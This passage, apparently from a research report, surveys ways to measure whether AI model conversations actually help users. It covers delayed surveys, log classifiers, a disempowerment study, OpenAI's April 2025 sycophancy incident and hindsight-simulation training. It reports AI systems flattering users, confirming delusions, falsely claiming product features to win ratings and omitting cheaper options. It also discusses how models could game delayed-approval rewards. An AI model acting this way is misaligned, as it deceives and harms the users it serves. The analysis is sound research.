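| Right after the chat | What will you do, and how likely is it to get you what you wanted? (0 to 100%) | Makes it possible to detect hindsight bias later | Writing down a plan may commit people to it |
| Ten days later | What did you do or decide not to do, and what happened? | Covers inaction and records the outcome | The other person may tell a different story |
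| Ten days later | What would you have done without the AI, and would it have gone better or worse? | Asks directly about benefit | The answer is a guess |
| Ten days later, after rereading the chat | Given only what you knew then, was it good advice? | Tries to separate the advice from the result | People can't fully ignore how things turned out |
| Ten days later, after rereading the chat | Are you glad you had this conversation, or do you wish you hadn't? (−3 to +3) | Measures reflective endorsement | Regret over not acting may come much later |

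The researcher should send everyone the second part on the same day, whether or not they have used the assistant again, and pay enough that people with nothing good to report also answer. Asking at least some participants the last question again after six months would help to catch regrets that take longer to develop. To compare assistants, the researcher should again assign participants to them at random.

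The questions are more informative together than separately. The woman in the opening example might have given a 7 on Tuesday and an 80% chance that her message would help. Ten days later, she rates the conversation −2 and says the advice was bad even given what she knew then, because she could have seen on Tuesday that the words didn't sound like her. Another user also gives −2 after a cold reply, but still thinks the advice was sensible. His answers are weaker evidence against the assistant, since he may have been unlucky.

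The predictions also provide a check that doesn't depend on regret. Suppose users of an agreeable assistant give their plans an 80% chance of success on average, and 50% succeed, while users of a more neutral assistant give theirs a 60% chance, and 55% succeed. With enough users, the researcher could conclude that the agreeable assistant had made people overconfident, even if both groups were equally glad they had asked.

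## Classifiers that infer benefit or harm from conversation logs

Questionnaires cover only the people who agree to fill them in, but companies already have their users' conversations. Users often reveal in them how things are going, by thanking the assistant, complaining, or coming back to report that a message it wrote made things worse. There are far too many conversations for people to read, so researchers use another AI model, called a classifier, to give each one a label such as "satisfied" or "regrets the advice". The label is a guess based on the text, and how well it measures benefit depends on what the researchers checked it against.

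### How a model labels a transcript

The process usually has four steps:

1. Researchers write a rubric that defines each label and gives examples. A rubric for regret might count "I wish I hadn't sent that" but not "I wish I'd asked you sooner".
2. They put the rubric and a transcript into a prompt and have a model answer in a fixed format. A prompt in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) requires a list of the rubric items that the conversation matches, a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence reason.
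3. People label a sample of conversations, ideally without seeing the model's answers, and the researchers compare the two sets of labels.
4. The model labels everything else, and the researchers publish only totals.

Privacy rules affect the last two steps. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues studied OpenAI's users without anyone looking at their messages. Software removed personal details before a model assigned the labels, and the team reported nothing about groups of fewer than 100 users. These rules protect users, but they also prevent researchers from reading the conversations behind a strange result. Researchers have to trust the check in step 3, which often uses conversations from a different source.

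On that check, a classifier's recall is the share of true cases it finds, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a different paper with the same title, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and shows how much the two can differ. One author labeled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the model's answers. One classifier found 78% of the conversations in which users were mainly expressing themselves, but only 35% of the conversations it put in that category belonged there. It therefore reported more than twice as many as there were (0.78 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.2). A second classifier in the same study, which sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use, was right 88% of the time, so good results for one label don't guarantee good results for another.

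### Learning to predict a thumbs-up

An influential early method came from Microsoft. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, had the model write its own rubric. They called the method SPUR. They gave GPT-4 conversations from Bing Copilot that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and had it list up to three signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in each. GPT-4 then condensed these lists into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. For a new conversation, it scored each sign 0 if absent and from 1 to 10 if present, according to how much it was likely to matter, and the researchers calculated

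satisfaction score = sum of the ten satisfaction scores − sum of the ten dissatisfaction scores

If a user thanks the assistant (8) and asks a curious follow-up question (5), but also corrects a mistake (6), the score is 7.

With about 400 rated conversations to learn from, SPUR scored 75.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. A simple statistical model scored 73.3, and GPT-4 without the rubric scored 68.3. SPUR's lead over the simple model was small, so its main advantage is that a developer can read the reasons for a score. A publicly available reward model, of the kind developers use in RLHF, scored 52.7. Lin and colleagues suggest that it scored lower because such models learn from the judgments of people outside the conversation.

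For the Copilot data, the correct answer was the thumbs-up or thumbs-down the user had clicked. A perfect classifier would therefore reproduce every thumbs-up, including those given for flattery. Suppose thumbs correlate 0.3 with benefit, and a classifier's scores correlate 0.6 with thumbs. If the scores are related to benefit only through thumbs, they will correlate only 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 with benefit.

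Classifiers can also cover people who never click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Running GPT-4 on Copilot's more than five billion conversations would have been too expensive, so the team trained two cheaper classifiers, one for gratitude and one for negative feedback, and ran them on live traffic for a week. Users gave more of their praise by clicking and more of their complaints in writing, so a company that counts only thumbs would overestimate how satisfied its users are.

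### What the next message suggests

Chatterji and colleagues used the user's next message, rather than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, to label the previous exchange as good, bad or unknown, as Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* explains. Exchanges labeled good went from about three times as common as those labeled bad to more than four times as common by mid-2025.

According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), conversations in which users expressed themselves had the highest ratio of good to bad exchanges, at seven to one. Multimedia and technical help had the lowest ratios. The ratio partly reflects how quickly users can detect a bad answer, and they can do so much faster with code that crashes than with advice about a quarrel. It therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT benefits people most when they talk about themselves.

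The human check was also weak. A blog post on the study's methods, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that it used only 149 conversations, from a public collection called WildChat, and that the people labeling them hardly agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.13:

κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

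If two labelers would agree 60% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.13 means they agreed about 65% of the time. Labels this inconsistent can't be used to show that a classifier is accurate. The measure has some other support. In a passage quoted by National Review, the paper reports that requests for information or advice got higher quality scores than other messages, both from the classifier and in users' direct feedback. But both are measures of momentary satisfaction, so their agreement doesn't show that either one tracks benefit.

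Most newer classifiers also aim to measure satisfaction. *BoRP* (2026) estimates it from a language model's internal activations instead of asking the model for a written judgment. Its stated target is immediate satisfaction, because retention data arrive too late for fast testing and a long session can mean that the user is either absorbed or confused. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to consider whether the user's problem was solved, whether the user expressed gratitude or frustration, and whether the conversation ended well. An assistant could do well on the last two criteria by flattering the user, without solving the problem.

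In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a model scored programming conversations from 1 to 5, and human reviewers agreed with it in over 87% of cases. The reviewers looked for thanks and complaints in the same transcripts, so their agreement shows that the model can identify these signals, but not whether the code worked a week later. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) used evidence from outside the transcript, comparing the sentiment in programmers' messages with whether they stopped using the tool.

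| Source | What it labels | What the researchers checked it against |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Satisfaction with Bing Copilot | Users' thumbs |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Good and bad exchanges with ChatGPT | Human labels for 149 public conversations, and direct user feedback |
| *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* | Satisfaction with help on code | Reviewers reading the same transcripts |
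| *Reading Between the Lines* | Sentiment in programmers' messages | Whether users left |

None of these checks used an outcome measure or a later, reflective judgment. Even the last one compared the labels with a choice to stay or leave, which reveals decision utility.

Written complaints can still be useful without a score because they often identify what went wrong, but they aren't necessarily easy to learn from. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on the content of users' feedback in two public collections of chats. The models improved on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

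### Three ways a conversation could mislead someone

Sharma and colleagues used a classifier to look for harm that users might not notice. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each of these problems. They compare this potential to that of a visit to the doctor, where patients can be disempowered even if the doctor is excellent, because they depend on the doctor to explain their illness and prescribe treatment.

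| Kind of potential | What could happen | Example of a mild case | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The assistant doesn't correct a wrong statistic | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The assistant's view of right and wrong replaces the user's own | The user occasionally asks for its opinion | The user trusts no other ethical guidance |
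| Action distortion | The user does things that don't reflect their values | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life |

Under this definition, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered, and the Turkish students who did worse on their math exam wouldn't automatically be either.

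Under the rubric, role-play isn't reality distortion if the user knows it is role-play, but confident claims about another person's private feelings are, such as telling a user that someone definitely wants them. Cases are more serious when health, safety or a large sum of money is at stake, and less serious when the user pushes back. The woman who asked for one draft on Tuesday would probably be rated mild for action distortion, because she wasn't handing over her decisions generally. The level of potential is therefore a poor guide to how badly a particular conversation turned out.

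### From 1.5 million chats to a few hundred

The sample was 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first discarded conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical requests, or in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%.

A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the three kinds of potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It used the same scale for four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability. If any kind of potential was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the distortion had occurred, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. Finally, it summarized the flagged conversations, and software grouped similar ones.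 A model then described each group using invented or altered quotations, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

| What the classifier found | Share of all chats | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
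| Signs of distorted value judgments | None found | 0 |

The second row includes users whose chats had only moderate potential, so it isn't a subset of the first. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, at between 0.01% and 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

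The false beliefs most often developed when an assistant agreed emphatically with something the user had brought up and the user then built on it. Assistants rarely invented the beliefs themselves. Users also asked for moral judgments of their partners and relatives, and rarely disputed the answers. In conversations about what to do, the most common pattern was for the assistant to write a complete script for a message or plan.

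### Can we trust the labels?

To test the main classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The classifier matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level of 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

The researchers tested the screening stage on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. It wrongly discarded about 12% of those in which the full classifier found moderate or severe potential for harm, which is tolerable for a rough estimate. There is less evidence that the labels of actual harm are accurate. The researchers adjusted the prompts until the model's labels matched their own on a handful of real examples. For value judgments, they couldn't find any examples to test.

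Rare events create a further difficulty, because even a very low rate of false alarms can swamp the true cases. If π is the share of chats with the problem, s the share of those that the classifier detects, and f the share of other chats that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 0.076% of chats have severe reality distortion potential, and a classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million chats, it would correctly flag 684 of the 760 true cases and wrongly flag about 999 others. Only about 41% of its 1,683 flags would be correct.

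| False-alarm rate | Correct flags per million chats | False alarms per million chats | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 684 | 9,992 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 684 | 999 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 684 | 100 | 87% |

Sharma's classifier flagged only 0.076% of chats as severe, so its false-alarm rate must have been below 0.1% even if every flag was wrong. Using two stages probably helped, because an ordinary chat was flagged only if both models misclassified it. But if the false-alarm rate was 0.04%, more than half of the flags were wrong. To be reasonably confident that the rate was lower than that, people would have to check about 7,500 ordinary chats and find no false alarms. The 50 chats in the test are too few to show this, especially as the team deliberately included many severe cases.

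A more practical check is to read only flagged chats from users who have given permission. If 80 of 200 flags were correct, the share of all flags that are correct would plausibly be between 33% and 47%, and the researchers could adjust their estimate.

How much false alarms matter depends on how a company uses the flags. If it wants to contact users who may be in trouble and only 41% of flags are correct, it will bother many people who are fine. If it wants to compare two versions of an assistant, it can tolerate more errors, but they will hide part of any improvement. In the example, a new version that halved the number of true cases would reduce flags by only 20%. Flags would also be more reliable in areas where severe cases are more common. If severe cases were ten times as common in relationship chats and the error rates stayed the same, 87% of the flags there would be correct.

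### Users approved of the flagged chats

The researchers next analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of ratings that were thumbs-up in flagged conversations with the share in all rated conversations.

| Conversations flagged for | Thumbs-up rate compared with all rated chats |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, for each of the three kinds | Higher |
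| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | Higher |
| Signs of distorted value judgments | Substantially lower |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | Substantially lower |

The first row is the most important, because it suggests that training on thumbs ratings could reward conversations that put users at risk. The pattern was similar in every subject area, so more generous ratings in conversations about relationships don't fully explain it. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The rubric also probably accounts for some of the gap, because it treats a chat as less serious if the user argues with the assistant, and users who argue are presumably less likely to give a thumbs-up.

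The results in the other rows are partly circular, because the classifier identified harmful actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who have just written that they regret something seldom click thumbs-up. The row on value judgments deserves the least weight, because the team never found a confirmed example to test that label on.

### Regret after a message, gratitude for a delusion

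The group descriptions show why approval differed. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that the assistant wrote or coached them to write, often to a partner, an ex or a relative. Many regretted it at once. They told the assistant "you made me do stupid things" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. Some had lost the relationship or made a quarrel worse.

In another group of about 50, users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, secret surveillance or the hidden feelings of a romantic interest. Some acted on these beliefs by canceling subscriptions, confronting people or ending relationships, and the consequences included lost money and isolation. Yet most still believed them, and their comments included "you've opened my eyes".

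The difference probably comes from what happened after the chat. Users who sent a message could get a reply from someone who knew them, and a cold reply is hard to misread. Users who believed they were under secret surveillance had no such check. If a relative objects, the relative may seem to be part of the plot, and the assistant is still there to confirm the belief. These users pass a simple test of later approval, but their approval is suspect because the assistant's influence produced it. A company that searched its logs for regret would find the first group and miss the second, although the second may have been harmed more.

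### Who leaves a rating

Rated conversations differ from typical ones. The screening model kept about 22% of the rated chats in its test, compared with 7% of ordinary traffic. The samples may come from different periods, but the threefold difference suggests that people are much more likely to rate the kinds of conversation Sharma and colleagues were looking for.

This makes trends in the ratings hard to interpret. The share of rated chats with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have behaved worse, or users may have grown more willing to confide in them. Better models could also raise the share without making worrying chats more common. Suppose users rate 100 chats a month, 50 because the assistant's code didn't work, and 5 of the other 50 have a worrying pattern.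 If a new model halves the coding failures, users will rate only 75 chats, and the worrying share will rise from 5% to 6.7%.

Sharma and colleagues found that the rise also occurred within high-risk subjects such as relationships, so a shift between subjects can't explain all of it. Given this kind of data, they are right not to attribute the rise to any single cause.

### Would training reward it?

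Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the researchers tested a preference model, also called a reward model, which scores answers during RLHF. Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers generated 3,600 artificial conversations in which a user made a request that could lead to a disempowering answer, such as asking the assistant to confirm a claim or make a decision. They kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 labeled each answer as disempowering or not. The researchers then had the preference model choose the best of N answers and measured how the share of disempowering answers among those chosen changed as N grew.

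For comparison, they included one imaginary preference model that always avoided disempowering answers and another that always chose them. If a fraction f of answers to a prompt are disempowering, these two end up with one at rates of

f^N for the model that avoids them

1 − (1 − f)^N for the model that chooses them

When f is 50% and N is 4, the rates are 6% and 94%. If the preference model favored neither outcome, the rate would stay at 50%.

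Results with the real preference model stayed close to the baseline. It didn't favor disempowering answers as strongly as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably penalize them either. Anthropic's training for honesty and harmlessness may have offset some of the effect of users' approval.

This result has two main weaknesses. The prompts were artificial and extreme, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary chats. The labels were also noisy. Opus sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference, and sometimes to two answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". This noise could hide a modest preference in either direction.

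### What a transcript leaves out

The study analyzes each conversation separately. If the woman in the quarrel had started a new chat on Wednesday, the classifier would have treated her as two users, a satisfied one asking for a draft and another asking about a cold reply. The logs would have included her regret on Thursday only if she had typed it into the chat, and they would not have included what happened to the couple a month later.

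For these reasons, Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably underestimates. Silent regret and unnoticed false beliefs do lower the figures, but false alarms and users who exaggerate or make things up raise them, so calling the figures a lower bound is too confident. Linking a user's conversations over time would help with some of these errors, but it would reduce privacy and still wouldn't reveal anything that people don't tell the assistant.

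A transcript also can't show whether the user was wise to defer to the AI. Someone with a tax form due at midnight and no interest in learning tax law may write "just tell me what to do", and so may someone who can't decide whether to shower or eat first. Even in the second case, giving the answer may be kind if the person is in crisis, and the researchers say safety should come before autonomy for such users.

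They also offer a more favorable reading of the high approval ratings, in which people may have a lasting desire to defer to AI, not just a passing weakness for easy answers. Adults willingly defer to doctors, coaches and religious teachers, and many are glad they did. On this reading, a thumbs-up for an assistant that takes over a decision could reflect a considered preference, and it would be paternalistic to treat it as a sign of a problem.

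Some users' own words suggest that this reading doesn't apply to everyone. In one group, people repeatedly asked for the same reassurance and often admitted that they couldn't stop. In another, people called the AI the only one they could talk to, and about half described this as a problem while continuing to do it. These users resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict more than a patient who trusts a good doctor. A model wrote these descriptions, and the researchers found that such summaries weren't always faithful to the chats. But if the descriptions are roughly right, some people who defer to an AI wish they didn't, while others may be content, and a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between them.

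## Attempts to train and evaluate assistants on later judgments or outcomes

If ratings can reward answers that don't help, one remedy is to judge assistants by what users think later or by what happens to those users. OpenAI promised to move in this direction after its April 2025 update made its model flatter users, and researchers have tried it on small models. Later judgments are slower and more expensive to collect than ratings, and a model might also learn to influence them.

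### What OpenAI missed in April 2025

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it individually. One was the new reward signal from thumbs ratings, which OpenAI still calls useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

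Before the launch, the automated tests and the A/B test generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the expert testers who had doubts were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite those doubts, relying on the automated and A/B test results.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong with the model. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

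In its first notice about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That may be a good idea, but the model's sycophancy became obvious within days, and directly testing whether the model praised bad ideas would have been quicker than a month of surveys. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and it committed to blocking launches over a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. Delayed measures are more useful for harms that nobody has thought to test for, or that don't show up in a conversation, such as becoming less satisfied with one's friends.

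OpenAI's accounts don't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. The company didn't report any test in which it removed one change at a time.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. But people also return because earlier advice went wrong, like the woman who came back on Wednesday with a cold reply from her partner. Return visits can also lead to subscriptions, so OpenAI has a financial reason to interpret them favorably.

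OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. The sample message has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Clicks on "This was helpful" would be poor evidence of benefit, because the message has no other button for someone who wants to stop after an unhelpful chat. When users ask questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help them think the decision through without making it for them.

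*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training to describe the values it wants Claude to have, comes closer to reflective endorsement. It accepts the kind of reliance a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but a person who has said they want to improve might not endorse relying on Claude in this way. Claude may support people who rely on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about them having other support. It should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, where people return because the friend adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

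Reflective endorsement depends on what a person would endorse, which Claude has to predict. The prediction is fairly reliable when a user wants help with code, but much less so when a user seems content to confide only in Claude. Anthropic also wants people to leave their conversations "feeling better off", but a flattering assistant can produce that feeling too.

These statements describe aims rather than measured results. In its August statement, OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but gave no figures. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the document and promise to be open about the gaps. Measurements can reveal such gaps. For example, researchers found that one of Anthropic's preference models didn't reliably penalize disempowering answers.

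### Rating advice after a simulated consequence

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and giving people bad advice to see what happens would be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated the consequences instead, using a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main example is a shopping chatbot that can see the features of three products, such as televisions, when the customer can't. Training works as follows:

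1. A language model plays a customer who has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and talks to the chatbots of two stores.
2. The simulated customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. The model simulates the outcome. In the version called partial hindsight, the customer learns whether the chosen product meets the requirement.
4. The customer picks the store that gave better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot to produce conversations like the preferred one.

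For comparison, they trained other chatbots on immediate feedback, which leaves out step 3. A customer who rates a chat immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction:

immediate rating ≈ expected benefit, given what the customer believes after the chat

hindsight rating ≈ expected benefit, given what the simulation predicts

A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution. The false claim doesn't raise the hindsight rating, because the simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims about the product.

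Liang and colleagues scored the actual benefit as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the other scores 0.77.

Training Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 among simulated customers, on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71. Training it with partial hindsight raised the average benefit to 0.18. When Llama 2 7B simulated the outcomes itself, the average benefit was 0.12.

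The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of ten shopping tasks. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service after making their choice. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the task's requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

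| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings differ by only about 0.05 SD, but the later ratings differ by about 0.8 SD. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

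The study is good evidence that training on immediate approval can teach a model to mislead people, and that feedback on outcomes can reduce the problem. It is weaker evidence about commercial assistants, which companies also train for accuracy. The median participant finished in under five minutes, so the "later" rating came moments after the first, and no participant went on to use the television. Participants could only choose what to ask about and when to decide, and the researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance. The study therefore compares ten sets of replies from each chatbot, not 100 independent conversations.

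Shopping also suits the method unusually well because facts about products, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, are clear-cut. Training on shopping alone made the model more accurate on general tests of hallucination, raising its average score from 0.44 to 0.50. But its score on a test of sycophancy, which measures how much answers shift with the user's stated preferences, fell only from 68.5% to 66.7%. A chatbot trained to be truthful about products may therefore still flatter users about their personal conflicts.

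### Two proposals for measuring longer

In August 2026, two papers called for measuring effects that appear after a conversation ends. Anderson and colleagues want every major provider to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Developers would at first use surveys taken days or weeks later only to evaluate the assistant. They could train on the answers once researchers had shown that the answers were valid.

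For studies comparing groups of users, they suggest existing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. They would add questions about the decision or habit each study examines.

Mitchell and colleagues focus on how to collect long-term evidence. They point out that the timing of messages can matter as much as the content. Someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring the subject, but ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may indicate a serious problem. A classifier that examines each conversation separately can't detect that the thoughts recur from week to week.

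The first three methods in the table, listed from cheapest to most expensive, are training signals that Anderson and colleagues propose. The others are research methods that Mitchell and colleagues compare.

| Method | What it measures | Time covered | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers in single answers | For example, whether an answer invites the user to consider another person's view | One answer | Researchers must first show that the markers predict real benefits |
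| Predicted outcomes | A model's forecast of how a conversation will turn out | Part of a conversation | The model needs real outcomes to learn from |
| Comparing whole histories | Which conversations ended in less regret or more clarity | As long as the outcomes take | Collecting the outcomes is slow and expensive |
| Randomized trials | Questionnaires on matters such as loneliness and dependence | 3 to 12 weeks in the examples cited | People drop out or behave differently when observed |
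| Studies of real use | Changes in users' views, feelings and language | Potentially years | They can't prove cause, and companies hold most of the data |
| Simulated users | Risks too dangerous or too distant to study in people | Usually a few sessions | Long simulations become unrealistic |

Mitchell and colleagues also want to turn long-term measures into rewards or limits for training. They warn against inferring a person's state from text alone, since someone who never mentions being lonely may still be lonely. They recommend letting participants change what they share during a study, because following people for months creates a detailed record of their private lives.

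### Too few answers to learn from

Training uses huge numbers of judgments about single answers, whereas a month of someone's life yields one survey response that depends on hundreds of answers and much else. A standard rule of thumb shows how much this matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs about

people per group = 16 / d²

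Detecting a 0.1 SD difference in life satisfaction between two versions of an assistant takes about 1,600 people per group. A large company could manage that even if only one user in ten responded. But if a single answer changes life satisfaction by 0.001 SD, detecting its effect would take 16 million people per group. Broad questionnaires are therefore practical for choosing between finished models but nearly useless for training a model on individual answers.

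One solution is to ask about something closer to the conversation, such as whether a message got the reply the user wanted. The browser extension BITE showed that it is practical to link a later survey to a particular conversation. Another is to use predicted outcomes to divide the credit:

credit for an answer = predicted chance of success after it − predicted chance before it

Suppose a model predicts a 40% chance that a user's plan will work, and revises this to 55%, 50% and 70% after three answers. The answers earn 15, −5 and 20 points. If the user later reports success, the remaining 30 points bring the total to 60. Different predictions along the way would give the same total, because it depends only on the starting prediction and the real outcome. Errors in the predictions can therefore slow learning without changing which behavior earns the most reward overall. This no longer holds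 if the developer treats the last prediction as the outcome instead of waiting for the user's report. The assistant could then earn reward by making conversations look as if they will end well.

Longer follow-ups give a more complete picture of an assistant's value, but with diminishing returns. Liang and colleagues show that if each period counts γ times as much as the one before, a follow-up covering n periods can miss up to γⁿ of the total possible value. With weekly periods and γ = 0.9, a five-week follow-up can miss up to 59% and a 30-week follow-up up to about 4%, but the company will probably have replaced the model by the end of those 30 weeks.

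### When the simulation is wrong

Simulated hindsight avoids waiting for real outcomes, but the simulation has to be realistic. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customers by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority in all ten. However, that result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%, and a majority can be as narrow as 16 to 14.

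Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no incentive to deceive, because what it says can't influence the errors. This is a good answer to worries about deception, but the chatbot can still exploit the errors by steering people toward choices whose consequences the simulation gets wrong. If a simulator has learned from stories in which angry messages lead to apologies, an assistant trained on it will encourage angry messages, and its honesty about the situation won't help a user who never gets the predicted apology.

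Developers could limit this problem by regularly comparing simulated outcomes with real ones that users agree to report. Until someone does this for relationship advice, simulated hindsight is better suited to purchases, bookings and other tasks whose results are easy to check.

### Someone has to choose the outcome

A man who leaves an unhappy marriage may score lower on life satisfaction and relationships for a year and still be sure he was right to leave. An assistant trained to raise those scores might encourage him to stay. When scores and a person's own judgment disagree like this, Anderson and colleagues would have providers disclose what each mode optimizes and let users override it. Asking the man beforehand what his goals are would also help, although the conversation may change them.

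His wife's well-being also matters, but she doesn't fill in the survey. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people, but such harm is hard to measure when those people never use the assistant.

Some developers may prefer to leave training unchanged and rely on features such as break reminders or a coaching mode. Anderson and colleagues argue that these features would constantly have to counteract a model that has learned to seek approval. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Features are also much easier to remove than a trained habit if users dislike them.

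### Learning to produce endorsement

A model trained on later approval could also learn to make people feel glad about advice that didn't help them. Liang and colleagues found a small example in which a simulated customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 one was suitable, and the customer bought it. With partial hindsight, the customer would learn that the racks were adjustable but not that the other suitable dishwasher was $180 cheaper, and so would be satisfied.

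This is one case from a simulation, so it doesn't show how common the problem would be. Full hindsight, in which the simulated customer sees all the relevant information, would reveal the omission, but real users rarely learn about the options they weren't offered.

An assistant can also influence how people interpret what happened. If an assistant had told the woman on Wednesday that her partner's cold reply proved she was right to be firm, she might have been glad on Thursday that she sent the message. Training on later approval could also reward conversations like those in which users thanked Claude for confirming their conspiracy theories. Later approval may therefore still reflect charm rather than benefit, with charm now including anything that makes people glad afterward.

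Later approval is still harder to win by deception than immediate approval. The dishwasher customer overpaid but got adjustable racks, while a chatbot trained on immediate feedback sold the same customer a model that might not have had them. Developers could make such deception harder still by combining later approval with outcomes the assistant can't reinterpret, such as whether the user got the job.

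Developers could also treat regret as a limit instead of a target. If a model only has to keep regret below 10%, training doesn't reward it for talking users out of their regrets to bring the rate down from 9% to 3%. The safest approach is to keep later judgments out of training and use them only to decide whether to release a model, although, as with ratings, this gives only partial protection.

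An experiment could detect some of this influence. When users return after acting on advice, the developer could survey a random half of them before they talk to the assistant again and the other half afterward. If 60% of the first group and 75% of the second were glad they took the advice, the extra 15 points would have come from the new conversation, not from how the advice turned out.
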